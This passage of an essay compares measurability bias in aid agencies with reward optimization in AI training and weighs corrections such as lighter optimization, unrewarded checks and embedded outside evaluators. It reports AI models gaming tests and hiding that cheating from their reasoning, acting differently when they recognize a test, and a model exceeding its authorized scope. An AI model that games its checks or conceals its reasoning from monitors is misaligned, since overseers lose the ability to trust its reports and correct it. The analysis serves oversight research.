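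The official codes for aid sectors are too crude to sort projects this way, since vaccine delivery shares a code with nutrition services and support for nursing. Honig therefore picked sectors where anyone can see the result, mostly infrastructure such as roads and power lines, and compared them with administrative work in related fields, such as managing transport. In fragile countries, autonomy affected how well projects held up in the administrative sectors but not in the easily observed ones.

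That result fits the idea that judgement matters most where checking is hard, but the evidence is thin. The strongest effects come from groups of 39, 55 and 160 projects. When Honig pooled all 1,530 administrative projects, the 0.228 in the formula became 0.192, slightly lower than for all projects together. If the benefit came mainly from hard-to-check work, the pooled figure should be higher.

Honig's eight case studies compare USAID and DFID in Liberia and South Africa. In the mid-2000s, both agencies wanted South African municipalities to manage their money better. USAID paid for training sessions and counted attendance, which one person involved called "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years and let them set their own goals. USAID's sessions took place and its attendance figures were accurate, but there is very little evidence that the training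 worked. DFID's advisers often changed how the municipalities operated, though Honig doesn't call their project an overwhelming success.

Targets worked better in one of the cases. Devpolicy Blog's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018) describes two efforts to stop mothers passing HIV to their children. USAID measured the delivery of antiretroviral drugs and was highly successful, while DFID's open-ended approach failed because nobody concentrated on the simple task of delivering the drugs.

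USAID appears only in Honig's case studies, not in his data, because it didn't rate the overall success of its projects. It did have about 200 standard indicators, recently cut from 500.

The main weakness of the statistics is that the agencies rated their own projects. An agency that is always generous doesn't bias the result, because Honig compares each agency only with itself. But staff with more freedom might also be freer to overrate their work, especially in fragile countries where few outsiders can check, and that would produce the same pattern. The result didn't change when Honig controlled for whether project staff, an independent unit or an outside contractor had done the rating. He also read the archives of about a dozen World Bank projects without knowing their ratings, and his own scores never differed from the official ones by more than a point. But a point is larger than the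 effect he is measuring, and honest ratings at the World Bank don't show that DFID's were honest, which the result partly depends on.

### Matching the levels

Honig's evidence modestly supports the view that aid did better when people could look past the measure. To see whether AI training lacks this ability, we have to match the corresponding parts of the two systems. The developer corresponds to the funder, because it chooses what to reward. The reward corresponds to the results target, and the model to the field worker. The training update corresponds to the rule that turns results into money, and neither can judge whether the target is sensible. Saying that a funder can ignore a metric and a training update can't therefore compares a group of people with a procedure.

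| In aid | In AI training | Able to notice a bad measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and private donors | Investors and customers | Sometimes |
| Funder | Developer | Yes |
| Rule that turns results into money | Weight update | No |
| Field worker | Model | Often, but training can remove a model's tendency to act on it |

The difference in the bottom row is real. In Liberia, DFID was helping the health ministry set up an office of financial management. DFID's staff saw that the office had the wrong people and had them replaced before there was any data on its performance. A model can do something similar within a single task. It was pretrained on a lot of good code, so it may write a correct program even when a badly designed test would reject it.

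The update then makes that choice less likely. Suppose the test accepts only the solution its author had in mind and fails other correct programs. Seven of eight attempts match that solution and pass, while the eighth is also correct but fails. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the normalized reward is about +0.38 for each passing attempt and −2.65 for the eighth. After enough such rounds, the model will hardly ever write the program the test rejects. An officer who loses a bonus for ignoring a target may also start following it, but she still knows that the target is wrong.

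This process happens more slowly in aid agencies. Honig argues that autonomy attracts and keeps good staff, because people go where they can make decisions. If so, tight targets gradually drive out the people most likely to question them. An agency that manages by numbers for twenty years may end up with few employees who would work any other way, even if everyone it hired had good judgement when they joined.

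### A funder that pays only for proof

The comparison is closer when the funder has given up its discretion. A foundation might be allowed to fund only programmes that have succeeded in a randomized trial. If its staff visit a court reform that hasn't met this standard and become convinced that it works, they still can't fund it, however often they visit. For any individual grant, this foundation is as unable to look past the measure as a weight update is.

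The foundation's trustees can still change the rules, and its staff can decide which programmes to put through a trial, just as a developer can change the reward and choose the tasks. In both the foundation and the training run, people have discretion over the rule but not over how it decides each case.

The rule-bound foundation harms neglected work more in one way, because a dollar it spends on bed nets can't go to court reform, whereas rewarding a model for code need not reduce its legal skill. But the update is harder to get around. The foundation's staff could describe the court reform as a pilot for a future trial, or mention it to a friend at another foundation, and the update allows no such workarounds.

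Real funders fall between this foundation and a free agent. Some aid contracts pay directly for verified outputs. More often, politicians restrict an agency's spending in advance. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2006 that earmarks, which fix what an agency must spend money on, covered almost three-quarters of USAID's budget. In Liberia, at least some key USAID officials wanted to join DFID and other donors in a shared health fund, but restrictions from Congress prevented it. USAID instead built a parallel system with fixed targets, which it had to keep revising, at some cost, as conditions changed.

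### What a developer can do

A developer has several ways to affect qualities that its automatic checks miss. It chooses the pretraining data, which gives the model abilities that no reward covers. It can write principles for how the model should behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, and train the model on answers that follow them. It can also ask people which answers they prefer, add tasks of a neglected kind, or stop a run early. Stopping early would have avoided most of the false gains in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

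Most of these methods add another measure. A human rating is also a proxy, and a written principle affects training only once somebody turns it into examples or scores. Still, a developer with several imperfect signals is better off than one with a single check, provided the signals don't share the same faults.

These choices are also coarse. An aid officer can visit one clinic and change one project, but a developer can't check and correct each answer. One pass through the exercises in the *Rate or Fate?* run would produce about 82,000 answers, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 34 working weeks. So the developer judges the data, the reward and the finished model, and lets the update determine everything in between.

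As a last resort, a developer can decline to release a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in the company's own tests. People had to make the decision to shelve it outside the training process, and it probably cost OpenAI a good deal.

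That decision still concerned something OpenAI could test, since it is fairly easy to check whether a model did things it had no permission to do. A model whose advice slightly worsened people's judgement would have raised no such alarm. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests. Developers can look past a good score, but they seem most likely to do so when another test gives them a reason.

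### Why people keep measures they distrust

In the Center for Global Development's *Managing Better* (2020), Honig admits he was wrong to assume at first that aid agencies used bad targets because they didn't know the harm the targets did. When he presented his findings, agency staff already knew, and surprisingly often so did the politicians and board members above them. One World Bank executive director told him, in Honig's paraphrase, that setting targets didn't get him what he wanted but "it's the only way I can move the system at all".

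An agency's freedom to act on what it sees depends largely on its politics. DFID had its own cabinet minister, three-year budgets, and a level of aid spending that Parliament had written into law. USAID reported to the State Department and got its money a year at a time, often late. The main American foreign aid law runs to 384 pages, and the comparable British laws to fewer than 40. Honig's index ranks DFID second of 33 agencies for autonomy and USAID thirtieth. In his South African interviews, "Congress" came up thirteen times and "Parliament" once, in a comparison of DFID with USAID.

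An agency that fears for its survival needs numbers to defend itself, which is also why Brian Atwood embraced them in the 1990s. They didn't save USAID in 2025, but discretion didn't protect DFID either. Britain merged it into the Foreign Office in 2020 and soon cut the aid budget below the level set in law. An agency can evidently lose its freedom to use judgement for reasons unrelated to how well it used that freedom.

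Competition puts similar pressure on AI developers. Most investors and customers compare models by their benchmark scores. A developer may know that a benchmark rewards the wrong thing, but if it trains for quality that the benchmark ignores, its model will look worse than a rival's. Clarke's police chief has the same difficulty, since switching off the software makes the reported figures worse. Delaying a release hurts a developer more, because customers can go elsewhere in the meantime.

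The parallel is imperfect because customers can't order a developer to chase a benchmark the way Congress can order USAID to report on an indicator. A developer with a strong product can ignore a bad benchmark, and customers who use a model every day learn things about it that no benchmark shows. I know of no index of autonomy for AI developers that would let a researcher repeat Honig's comparison, so the claim that competition narrows developers' discretion rests on reasoning and examples.

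### The man who refused the vinegar

The history of computing is a more encouraging precedent than the history of aid. By the 1950s, computers could solve many problems that had been out of reach, as long as somebody could turn them into arithmetic. People went on caring about love and justice, which nobody could turn into arithmetic, though an observer at the time might have worried that they would stop.

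People dropped the new methods where they failed, as George Dantzig did after his program included 500 gallons of vinegar in his diet. (Versions of the story differ on the amount, which is probably exaggerated.) The same method later became very useful for planning. If people treat powerful new optimizers this way, measurability bias in AI should be mild and temporary.

The most important reply is that Dantzig's program only gave advice. Its answer was a list on paper, which couldn't affect his health unless he bought the food and ate it, so he could experiment at almost no risk. If the program had been able to place orders, he might not have noticed a mistake until the food arrived. Many AI systems now act directly, by changing code, sending messages or running experiments, and people often see the result only afterwards.

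A plausible wrong answer is also harder to reject than an absurd one. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) describes another diet calculation, the poverty line that Mollie Orshansky proposed for the United States in the 1960s. The average family then spent a third of its income on food, so she reasonably multiplied the cost of a cheap, adequate diet by three. Families now spend a much smaller share of their income on food, but the government still uses a version of her line, adjusted for inflation. The figure has lasted because it never looked absurd and because changing it would alter who counts as poor.

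The computing precedent also uses the wrong test, because the forecast about AI could come true even if people remember the things they can't measure. At USAID, Natsios and his colleagues constantly argued for good governance, and it still got only a small share of the budget. Computing could likewise have moved money and authority towards whatever computers handled well without changing anyone's values.

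Dantzig (1990) recalls that he ran the Combat Analysis Branch of the Air Force's Statistical Control office during the war, and that linear programming came out of an effort in 1946 and 1947 to mechanize the Air Force's planning. He started from a model of the national economy and had to add an "objective function as a way to drive the system", a quantity for the plan to maximize, much like a reward. Robert McNamara, with whom Natsios begins his history of measurement in aid, also served in Statistical Control during the war. So Dantzig's harmless use of numerical planning and McNamara's harmful one share some of their origins. Dantzig applied it to his own diet and could reject the result, but McNamara applied it to a government department, where the people who lived with the results did not choose the numbers.

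Social media is a more recent example. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm trained to maximize clicks can learn to push its users toward extreme views, because people with such views are more predictable and so easier to satisfy. The algorithm acts directly on millions of people at once, and no user can see what it is doing to the others. If Russell is right, one of the first large uses of optimization without someone like Dantzig checking the results went badly. But researchers disagree about the size of the algorithm's effect, which is hard to separate from that of users' own choices.

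Finally, the forecast is mainly about a time when AI systems run a very large part of the economy, a far larger scale than that of Dantzig's diet or USAID's indicators. The diet does show that people are good at rejecting a bad answer when they see it before it takes effect, bear the consequences themselves and can tell that it is bad. Many everyday uses of AI meet these conditions, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

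### Speed and copies

People who can reject a bad measure still need time to notice that it is bad, and aid and AI move at very different speeds. The trial of teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh took five years to produce its longest-term results, and Natsios's staff expected to wait even longer for a fall in child mortality. USAID's missions were reporting on their indicators by the mid-1990s, but Honig's first statistics on how such management affects projects appeared only in 2014.

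In hours or days, a small training run can exploit a flaw in the reward as thoroughly as an organization might over many years, because the algorithm learns from each round of attempts which behaviour scores well. Nobody has to think of cheating, discuss it with colleagues or overcome scruples.

Mistakes also spread differently among aid agencies than among copies of a model. USAID's training sessions affected the municipalities in one programme. DFID was working on the same problem in South Africa with another method, and by some accounts officials there who saw the difference pressed USAID to place advisers too, which it eventually did. The second approach helped to correct the first. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw from training is in all of them, and no copy behaves differently to show that anything is wrong. Aid agencies also copy one another, as they did with USAID's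 planning template, but each could use the template in its own way.

Copying makes rare flaws matter. Suppose a model gives harmful advice once in 10,000 replies. A reviewer who reads 1,000 replies has less than a one in ten chance of seeing a single case. If the model sends 100 million replies a day, it will give the harmful advice 10,000 times before the next morning. The harm a flaw does before anyone corrects it is roughly

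$$H = n\,h\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{fix}})$$

where $n$ is the number of times a day the flaw takes effect, $h$ is the harm each time, and the two values of $t$ are the days people need to notice the flaw and to fix it. In aid, $n$ is small and both times are long. In AI, $n$ can be enormous, but the times can be much shorter.

AI's clearest advantage over human institutions is how quickly a flaw can be fixed. Changing how USAID's staff worked meant new rules, new training and usually a fight with Congress. A developer with a better reward can retrain a model once and update every copy it serves, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

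### How long a bad coding test lasted

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used for its comparison with human maintainers, shows how quickly people can correct a measure. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as an improvement on an earlier benchmark, after software developers screened the problems for faults. Its 500 problems became a standard way to compare coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

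*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a good programmer working from the description would fail.

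Eighteen months is quick by the standards of aid. The speed of AI helped, since many models had attempted the same problems many times and OpenAI could use their repeated failures to decide where to look. An aid agency cannot repeat a project in the same ministry hundreds of times. A benchmark is also far easier to replace than a law on performance reporting.

The correction was slow, though, compared with the models' progress. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR's time horizon grew about twelvefold when measured by the benchmark's tests but only fourfold when measured by maintainers' decisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on how far the system has moved before the designer replaces the objective, not on how many months have passed. A developer that had trained on similar tests during that period would have taught its models the same faults.

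OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because its models competed on the benchmark, and a company is more likely to criticize a test that no longer distinguishes its products from others. But the faults were real, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) also rates the benchmark as flawed. Outsiders could judge for themselves because the problems and tests were public, and anyone who reads Python can tell whether a test rejects a working program.

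A faster training cycle shortens the time to fix any flaw, but it shortens the time to notice one only if somebody can recognize it. If a model's advice left people like Bob slightly worse at judging candidates, an audit of 138 conversations might not detect this. Finding the effect would probably take the kind of study that aid researchers run, with a control group and a wait of several years. In the meantime, the developer might have replaced the model a dozen times and passed the flaw on each time because no test had caught it.

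## Which corrections from aid and philanthropy could work for AI

People in aid and philanthropy have tried or proposed several corrections for measurability bias, and most have a counterpart in AI training. Each can work only if someone has information beyond the score, the authority to act on it, and time to act while it still matters. OpenAI could retire SWE-bench Verified because all three conditions were met, but a subtle flaw in a model's advice may meet none of them.

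### Weaker rewards for measured results

A funder that distrusts a measure can attach fewer consequences to it. Natsios wanted Washington to judge aid programmes much less by how quickly they spent their money, because good work in a fragile country is slow. In his 2020 brief for the Center for Global Development, Honig urges agencies to loosen control wherever a measure distorts effort, and to trust field staff until they prove untrustworthy, though he accepts that some will abuse that trust. The evidence for his advice is mostly his own finding that projects in difficult countries hold up better when staff have more discretion.

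Loosening control is difficult. DFID's Smart Rules gave field staff more flexibility, but DFID also created the role of Senior Responsible Officer. Honig thinks the people in that role became cautious to protect themselves, and that the agency therefore left much of the new flexibility unused.

The counterpart in AI training is to optimize less, by stopping a run early or raising β, the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. This works well when the score tracks quality fairly well early in training but poorly later. In Kwa and colleagues' example, raising β from 0.5 to 2 eliminates most of the score but little real quality.

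It works less well against a trick. Take the hard exercise that a pretrained model solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fakes once in 1,000. The formula for the best possible model under a penalty gives these results:

| Penalty β | Fools the tests | Solves the exercise | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 42% | 4% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |

The higher penalty reduces cheating only by making the model pass the tests less often. In every row the model cheats ten times for each honest solution, so the developer would do better to repair the tests.

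Lighter optimization also can't teach anything. It protects skills the model already has from damage, and it does nothing for skills it never had.

The developer has the authority to stop a run at any step, and it has time to do so if it examines the model at intervals. But it may lack information, because the training score usually keeps rising while quality stalls. Wang and colleagues could see the false gains growing only because they had two larger reward models that were not used in training. Without some second measure, a developer cannot know when to stop.

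### A reserved share for unproven bets

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, described "hits-based giving". A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good philanthropy does, so he was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

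This meant giving up several of GiveWell's rules. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence before making a grant or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky worried that staff who had to defend a grant in public would avoid complicated cases, even good ones. His example was policy for stabilizing the economy, which he considered very important but hard to explain. So staff argued for a grant in internal documents, and other people wrote the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. This separated choosing a project from reporting on it, which USAID's indicators had combined.

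The evidence for hits-based giving consists mainly of famous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admits that this evidence may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody has counted the similar bets that failed. Even the size of the best-known success is uncertain. Karnofsky quotes an estimate that the Green Revolution saved over a billion people, while Natsios credits its architect, Norman Borlaug, with saving 300 million and notes that nobody could report the 300 million figure until four decades after Borlaug's Nobel prize in 1970.

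The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, lists its own successes and disappointments in *Hits-Based Giving*. The successes include grants to David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein design, and support for campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The disappointments include gene-drive research against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, where the government never authorized most of the proposed funding. The list doesn't show what a more cautious funder would have achieved with the same money.

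In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) asked for this kind of comparison and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out his proposed study. The study would need a lot of data, because a funder that makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 12 percent chance of no successes. A funder with good judgement and bad luck may look the same for years as one with bad judgement.

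Hits-based giving still favors measurable work to some extent. Coefficient Giving says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and that it turns down a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. The successes it lists could all eventually be counted, as prizes, laws or corporate promises. So hits-based giving helps most with work that is slow or unlikely to succeed, and less with work whose success nobody could recognize even in hindsight.

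An AI developer could copy the idea by reserving a fixed share of its computing and its experts' time for hard-to-check skills, and not cutting that share when benchmark results are poor. But a grant recipient such as Baker can decide what to do next without a score, whereas a reinforcement learning run needs one. Most of the reserve would therefore have to support people looking for a usable training signal.

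For example, a team might follow a few hundred people like Bob through an election, give some of them help from a model, and find out a year later how well they understood the choice and whether they still endorse how they made it. Most projects like this would probably fail, but a successful one would give the developer examples or a grader that it could use on every later model.

Developers can afford such a reserve, but they would find it harder to protect than a foundation would. They have to satisfy customers and shareholders, and a developer that falls behind on coding may take money from the reserve first. Developers have begun to fund related work. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate advanced AI. That is about $200 million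 a year each, or half a percent of Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute and infrastructure, and it pays more for finding faults than for teaching neglected skills.

### Different yardsticks for different work

Natsios took his diagnosis from his former teacher, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who sorted government agencies by what their managers can observe. In a production agency, such as the one that pays American pensions, managers can see both the work and the result. Managers of workplace safety inspectors can watch the inspectors but can't easily see the outcome. The work of the Army's engineers is hard to supervise, but a finished bridge is easy to judge. Managers of diplomats can observe neither the work nor the result. Natsios thought USAID combined the last two types, and that reformers had tried to turn it into a production agency.

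He proposed dividing aid into service delivery, institution building and policy reform, and evaluating each differently. He would have kept most of the counts used for service delivery. For the other two he wanted "field impact evaluations". By this he meant sending teams of evaluators to several countries to interview the people a programme was supposed to help, not running trials with control groups. He would have exempted some work, including scholarships, think tanks and conflict prevention, from short-term indicators. He also wanted the officer who designed a project to stay with it until it ended. An evaluation that allowed for events outside her control would then affect her promotion.

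Natsios says USAID commonly used evaluations like these before the 1990s, but he doesn't show that its programmes were better then. A reader commenting on Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), a summary of his essay, complains that he never says what the new measures for institution building would be, and that agencies haven't overseen themselves very well either. Another reader partly answers this with examples from malaria work. Programmes counted nets, although household surveys already recorded parasites in people's blood. Someone could also assess whether the malaria office had enough qualified staff.

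Natsios and Honig also disagree about the facts. Natsios cites a 2005 study that found USAID delegated far more authority to its field managers than DFID or the World Bank did, while Honig's index puts USAID near the bottom and DFID near the top. The two probably measure different things, since an agency can delegate a lot to its missions while Congress restricts what those missions may do. Still, the disagreement makes it harder to tell from the aid record which arrangement works better.

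Wilson's types fit AI tasks quite well:

| Type of task | Example in AI | Suitable yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Work and result both visible | A short program with thorough tests | An automatic check |
| Only the work visible | Medical or legal advice | Experts who read how the model reached its answer |
| Only the result visible | A forecast from a system whose workings nobody can inspect | A score when the outcome arrives |
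| Neither visible | Months of strategic advice, with no record of the reasoning | Interviews with users, long afterwards |

Developers can record every step a model takes, an advantage over aid agencies, which can't record every conversation their officers have with a minister. Recording moves tasks from the bottom half of the table to the top, but it helps only if the records reflect what the model was actually doing and someone reads them.

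Developers already use different training signals for different work, such as answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones. Training on good examples with no score is also a counterpart to Natsios's exemption. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this made answers more appropriate, while training with each rubric made them less appropriate.

The separation is less complete than in aid. A clinic programme in Kenya and a court programme in Peru have different staff, so a bad target for one doesn't spoil the other. But all of a model's skills depend on the same weights, and Yin and colleagues saw mathematics training undo part of what chat training had taught. The order of training therefore matters, and so does retesting every type of task after each stage.

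Natsios's interviews with beneficiaries might work better for AI than they did for aid. A developer can randomly split willing users between two versions of a model, then ask both groups six months later how the advice turned out. USAID could never have done this with a ministry. People's answers would still be a proxy for the quality of the advice, since someone who got persuasive but misleading advice may be very satisfied with it. The developer would have the authority to act on the results, which would arrive in time for the next model, though usually not for the one tested.

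### Checks that nobody is rewarded on

A low-stakes check is informative because no one has a reason to game it. The federal tests described earlier showed that part of the gain on American state tests was not general skill, and Kenyan exams with no prizes attached showed the same about gains under a teacher bonus.

Benjamin Olken used a similar check in a 2007 study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The government told some villages that it would certainly audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. Olken then had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate what the materials had cost. The share of spending that had gone missing was 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit, but officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on those projects. The audits changed behaviour because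 they had consequences, and some of that change was evasion. Nobody was paid according to the engineers' samples, so Olken could use them to tell how much had improved.

In AI the direct counterpart is an evaluation that the developer never uses in training. Its scores can still mislead if the developer uses them to choose which model to release. Suppose ten candidate models vary in true quality and the evaluation's errors vary just as much. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but half of that lead will be error. With a hundred candidates the lead is about 3.5, and half of it is still error. The developer can detect this with little effort by testing the winner again on fresh questions, as long as the errors come from the particular questions and not from a fault that every version of the test shares.

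Publicity can also make a low-stakes test less reliable. Schools gain little from a high score on the federal tests, but a developer whose model tops a public benchmark gains customers, whether or not it trained on the questions. For a low-stakes evaluation of AI to be useful, developers would probably have to avoid advertising their scores as well as training on the test.

Another unrewarded check is the model's own reasoning, which current models write out at length before they answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it keeps this reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score its models in training. If a grader could see it, training would make any remark that lowered the score less likely, including an admission such as "I can't solve this, so I'll write something that fools the tests". In a 2025 experiment, an OpenAI team led by Bowen Baker penalized such remarks. Under strong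 pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from graders leaves people with something to read that training has not directly shaped to please them. The protection is incomplete, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so scoring the answer can also change the reasoning.

If a developer retrains a model until a monitor stops flagging dishonest reasoning, the monitor becomes a reward. The developer can instead find and fix the cause of the flags, such as an exercise whose tests are easy to fool. This takes longer, but the monitor remains useful as a check.

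Surprise inspections are also harder to use on AI, because a model can often infer from a task's contents that it is probably a test, whereas a school doesn't know which day the inspector will come. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. To avoid this, Apollo would have to watch models in ordinary use, which raises privacy questions. Unrewarded checks provide better information than the training score, but that information may get worse as models get better at recognizing tests.

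### Evaluators who don't work for the developer

Independent evaluators correct measurability bias only if they can judge the work itself. Throughout the period Natsios complains about, auditors, budget officials and an inspector general scrutinized USAID from outside the agency. By his account, they made measurability bias worse because they examined what they knew how to count. At one point, three separate bodies were evaluating the same capacity-building work in Iraq. He still wanted the inspector general's office to handle evaluation, for independence, but with development experts doing it.

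AI developers seem to agree, at least in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators with expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies then signed the voluntary White House Accord, which also calls for independent auditors or evaluators.

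Anthropic and OpenAI had put part of this into practice by late November 2026. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes the terms at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations. One of them, Transluce, set out its plans in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

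| Evaluator and host | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access like employees'; Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
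| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests capture deception and reward hacking | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Two of these bear directly on verifiable rewards. Transluce is testing the checks, much as Zhang did with extra unit tests, and METR can look for cheating in the training attempts. Working during training also lets them start earlier. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the finished model arrive too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally.

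The two companies differ most in the information they give outside evaluators. At Anthropic, METR can see internal systems but not customer data or the design of the models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the project because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

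Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three staff in October, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and attributes the dismissals to breaches of its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make it harder for evaluators who rely on conversations with staff to do their work.

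Time is short as well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people can't audit a leading AI company and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. A rough calculation supports him. Six people working full time for four months have about 250,000 minutes. If they spent all of it reading training attempts, at a minute each, they would cover about three small research runs like the one in *Rate or Fate?*. They will have to read a sample or use AI models, which may share blind spots with the models they are reading.

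Authority is the weakest condition. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can publish, which may be enough to embarrass a company, and Anthropic's evaluators at METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

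Financial ties complicate evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is better placed to displease AI companies because it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

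The state can supply the authority that these agreements lack. An Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, so the developers it covers won't be able to drop them when they become inconvenient. But a year is a long interval compared with the two months or so between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the Illinois audits mostly check that a company has the right documents, they could push developers towards work that auditors can verify, as compulsory audits did at USAID.

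Courts can also act, though usually after the harm is done. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents.

All of this scrutiny concerns dangerous behaviour. No evaluator in the table is responsible for checking whether a developer has neglected legal judgement or honest advice because nobody could score them. Evaluators could do this, but they would need lawyers, doctors and teachers as well as AI researchers, and a company would have to show them how it divides its training among tasks.

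### How the corrections compare

| Correction in AI | Information beyond the score | Authority to act | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter optimization | Only with a second measure of quality | Yes, the developer's | Yes, during the run |
| Reserved compute and expert time | Yes, from experts, but late | Yes, while investors and customers allow it | Years, so mostly for later models |
| Separate training and evaluation by type of task | Partly; more with follow-up interviews | Yes, the developer's | Months |
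| Evaluations and reasoning kept out of training | Yes, unless the model recognizes the test | Yes, but direct retraining spoils the check | Yes, before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within limits the developer sets | Little beyond publishing | Some, but the teams are small |
| Annual audits by law | Depends on what auditors can see | More, since the law requires them | Little between audits |

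The developer has the authority in most rows, so the corrections depend heavily on its willingness to use them. They also depend on one another. A developer needs an unrewarded check to know when to stop a run, and has a stronger reason to act on it if outsiders can also see the result. A company that adopted only lighter optimization would learn little and would have to explain a lower benchmark score to its customers.

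Only the reserved share and the separate yardsticks would improve neglected skills. The others mostly limit the damage that rewarded tasks can do.

### Professional pride, resignation and trained character

Some protections in aid came from the professional standards of the people doing the work, though no one designed them as a correction. An agronomist or a doctor at USAID could be ashamed of a project that met its targets and helped no one. Natsios wanted to keep such people longer by raising the years of service required for a pension from 20 to 30. Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat fee relies on something similar, since a builder with no bonus must still be willing to work carefully.

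An agency's best staff can also resign over a bad target, and their managers then lose skills they need and learn that something is wrong. A model can't resign. It can refuse a task, but a refusal earns no reward in training, and the update makes refusal less likely next time. The developer also wouldn't learn much from the refusal unless somebody read the failed attempts.

Resignations by staff at AI companies still work as a correction. Amodei made his pledge to embed evaluators after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. But they depend on staff seeing the problem, and a developer that automates more of its research will have fewer people in a position to object.

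Developers try to give models something like professional standards by training them to follow written principles about honesty and care. A trained character meets two of the conditions surprisingly well, because the model sees every task in full, which no reviewer does, and can act at once. In deployment, the model also has a little authority, because it can do the unscored part of a job properly or tell the user that a test looks wrong.

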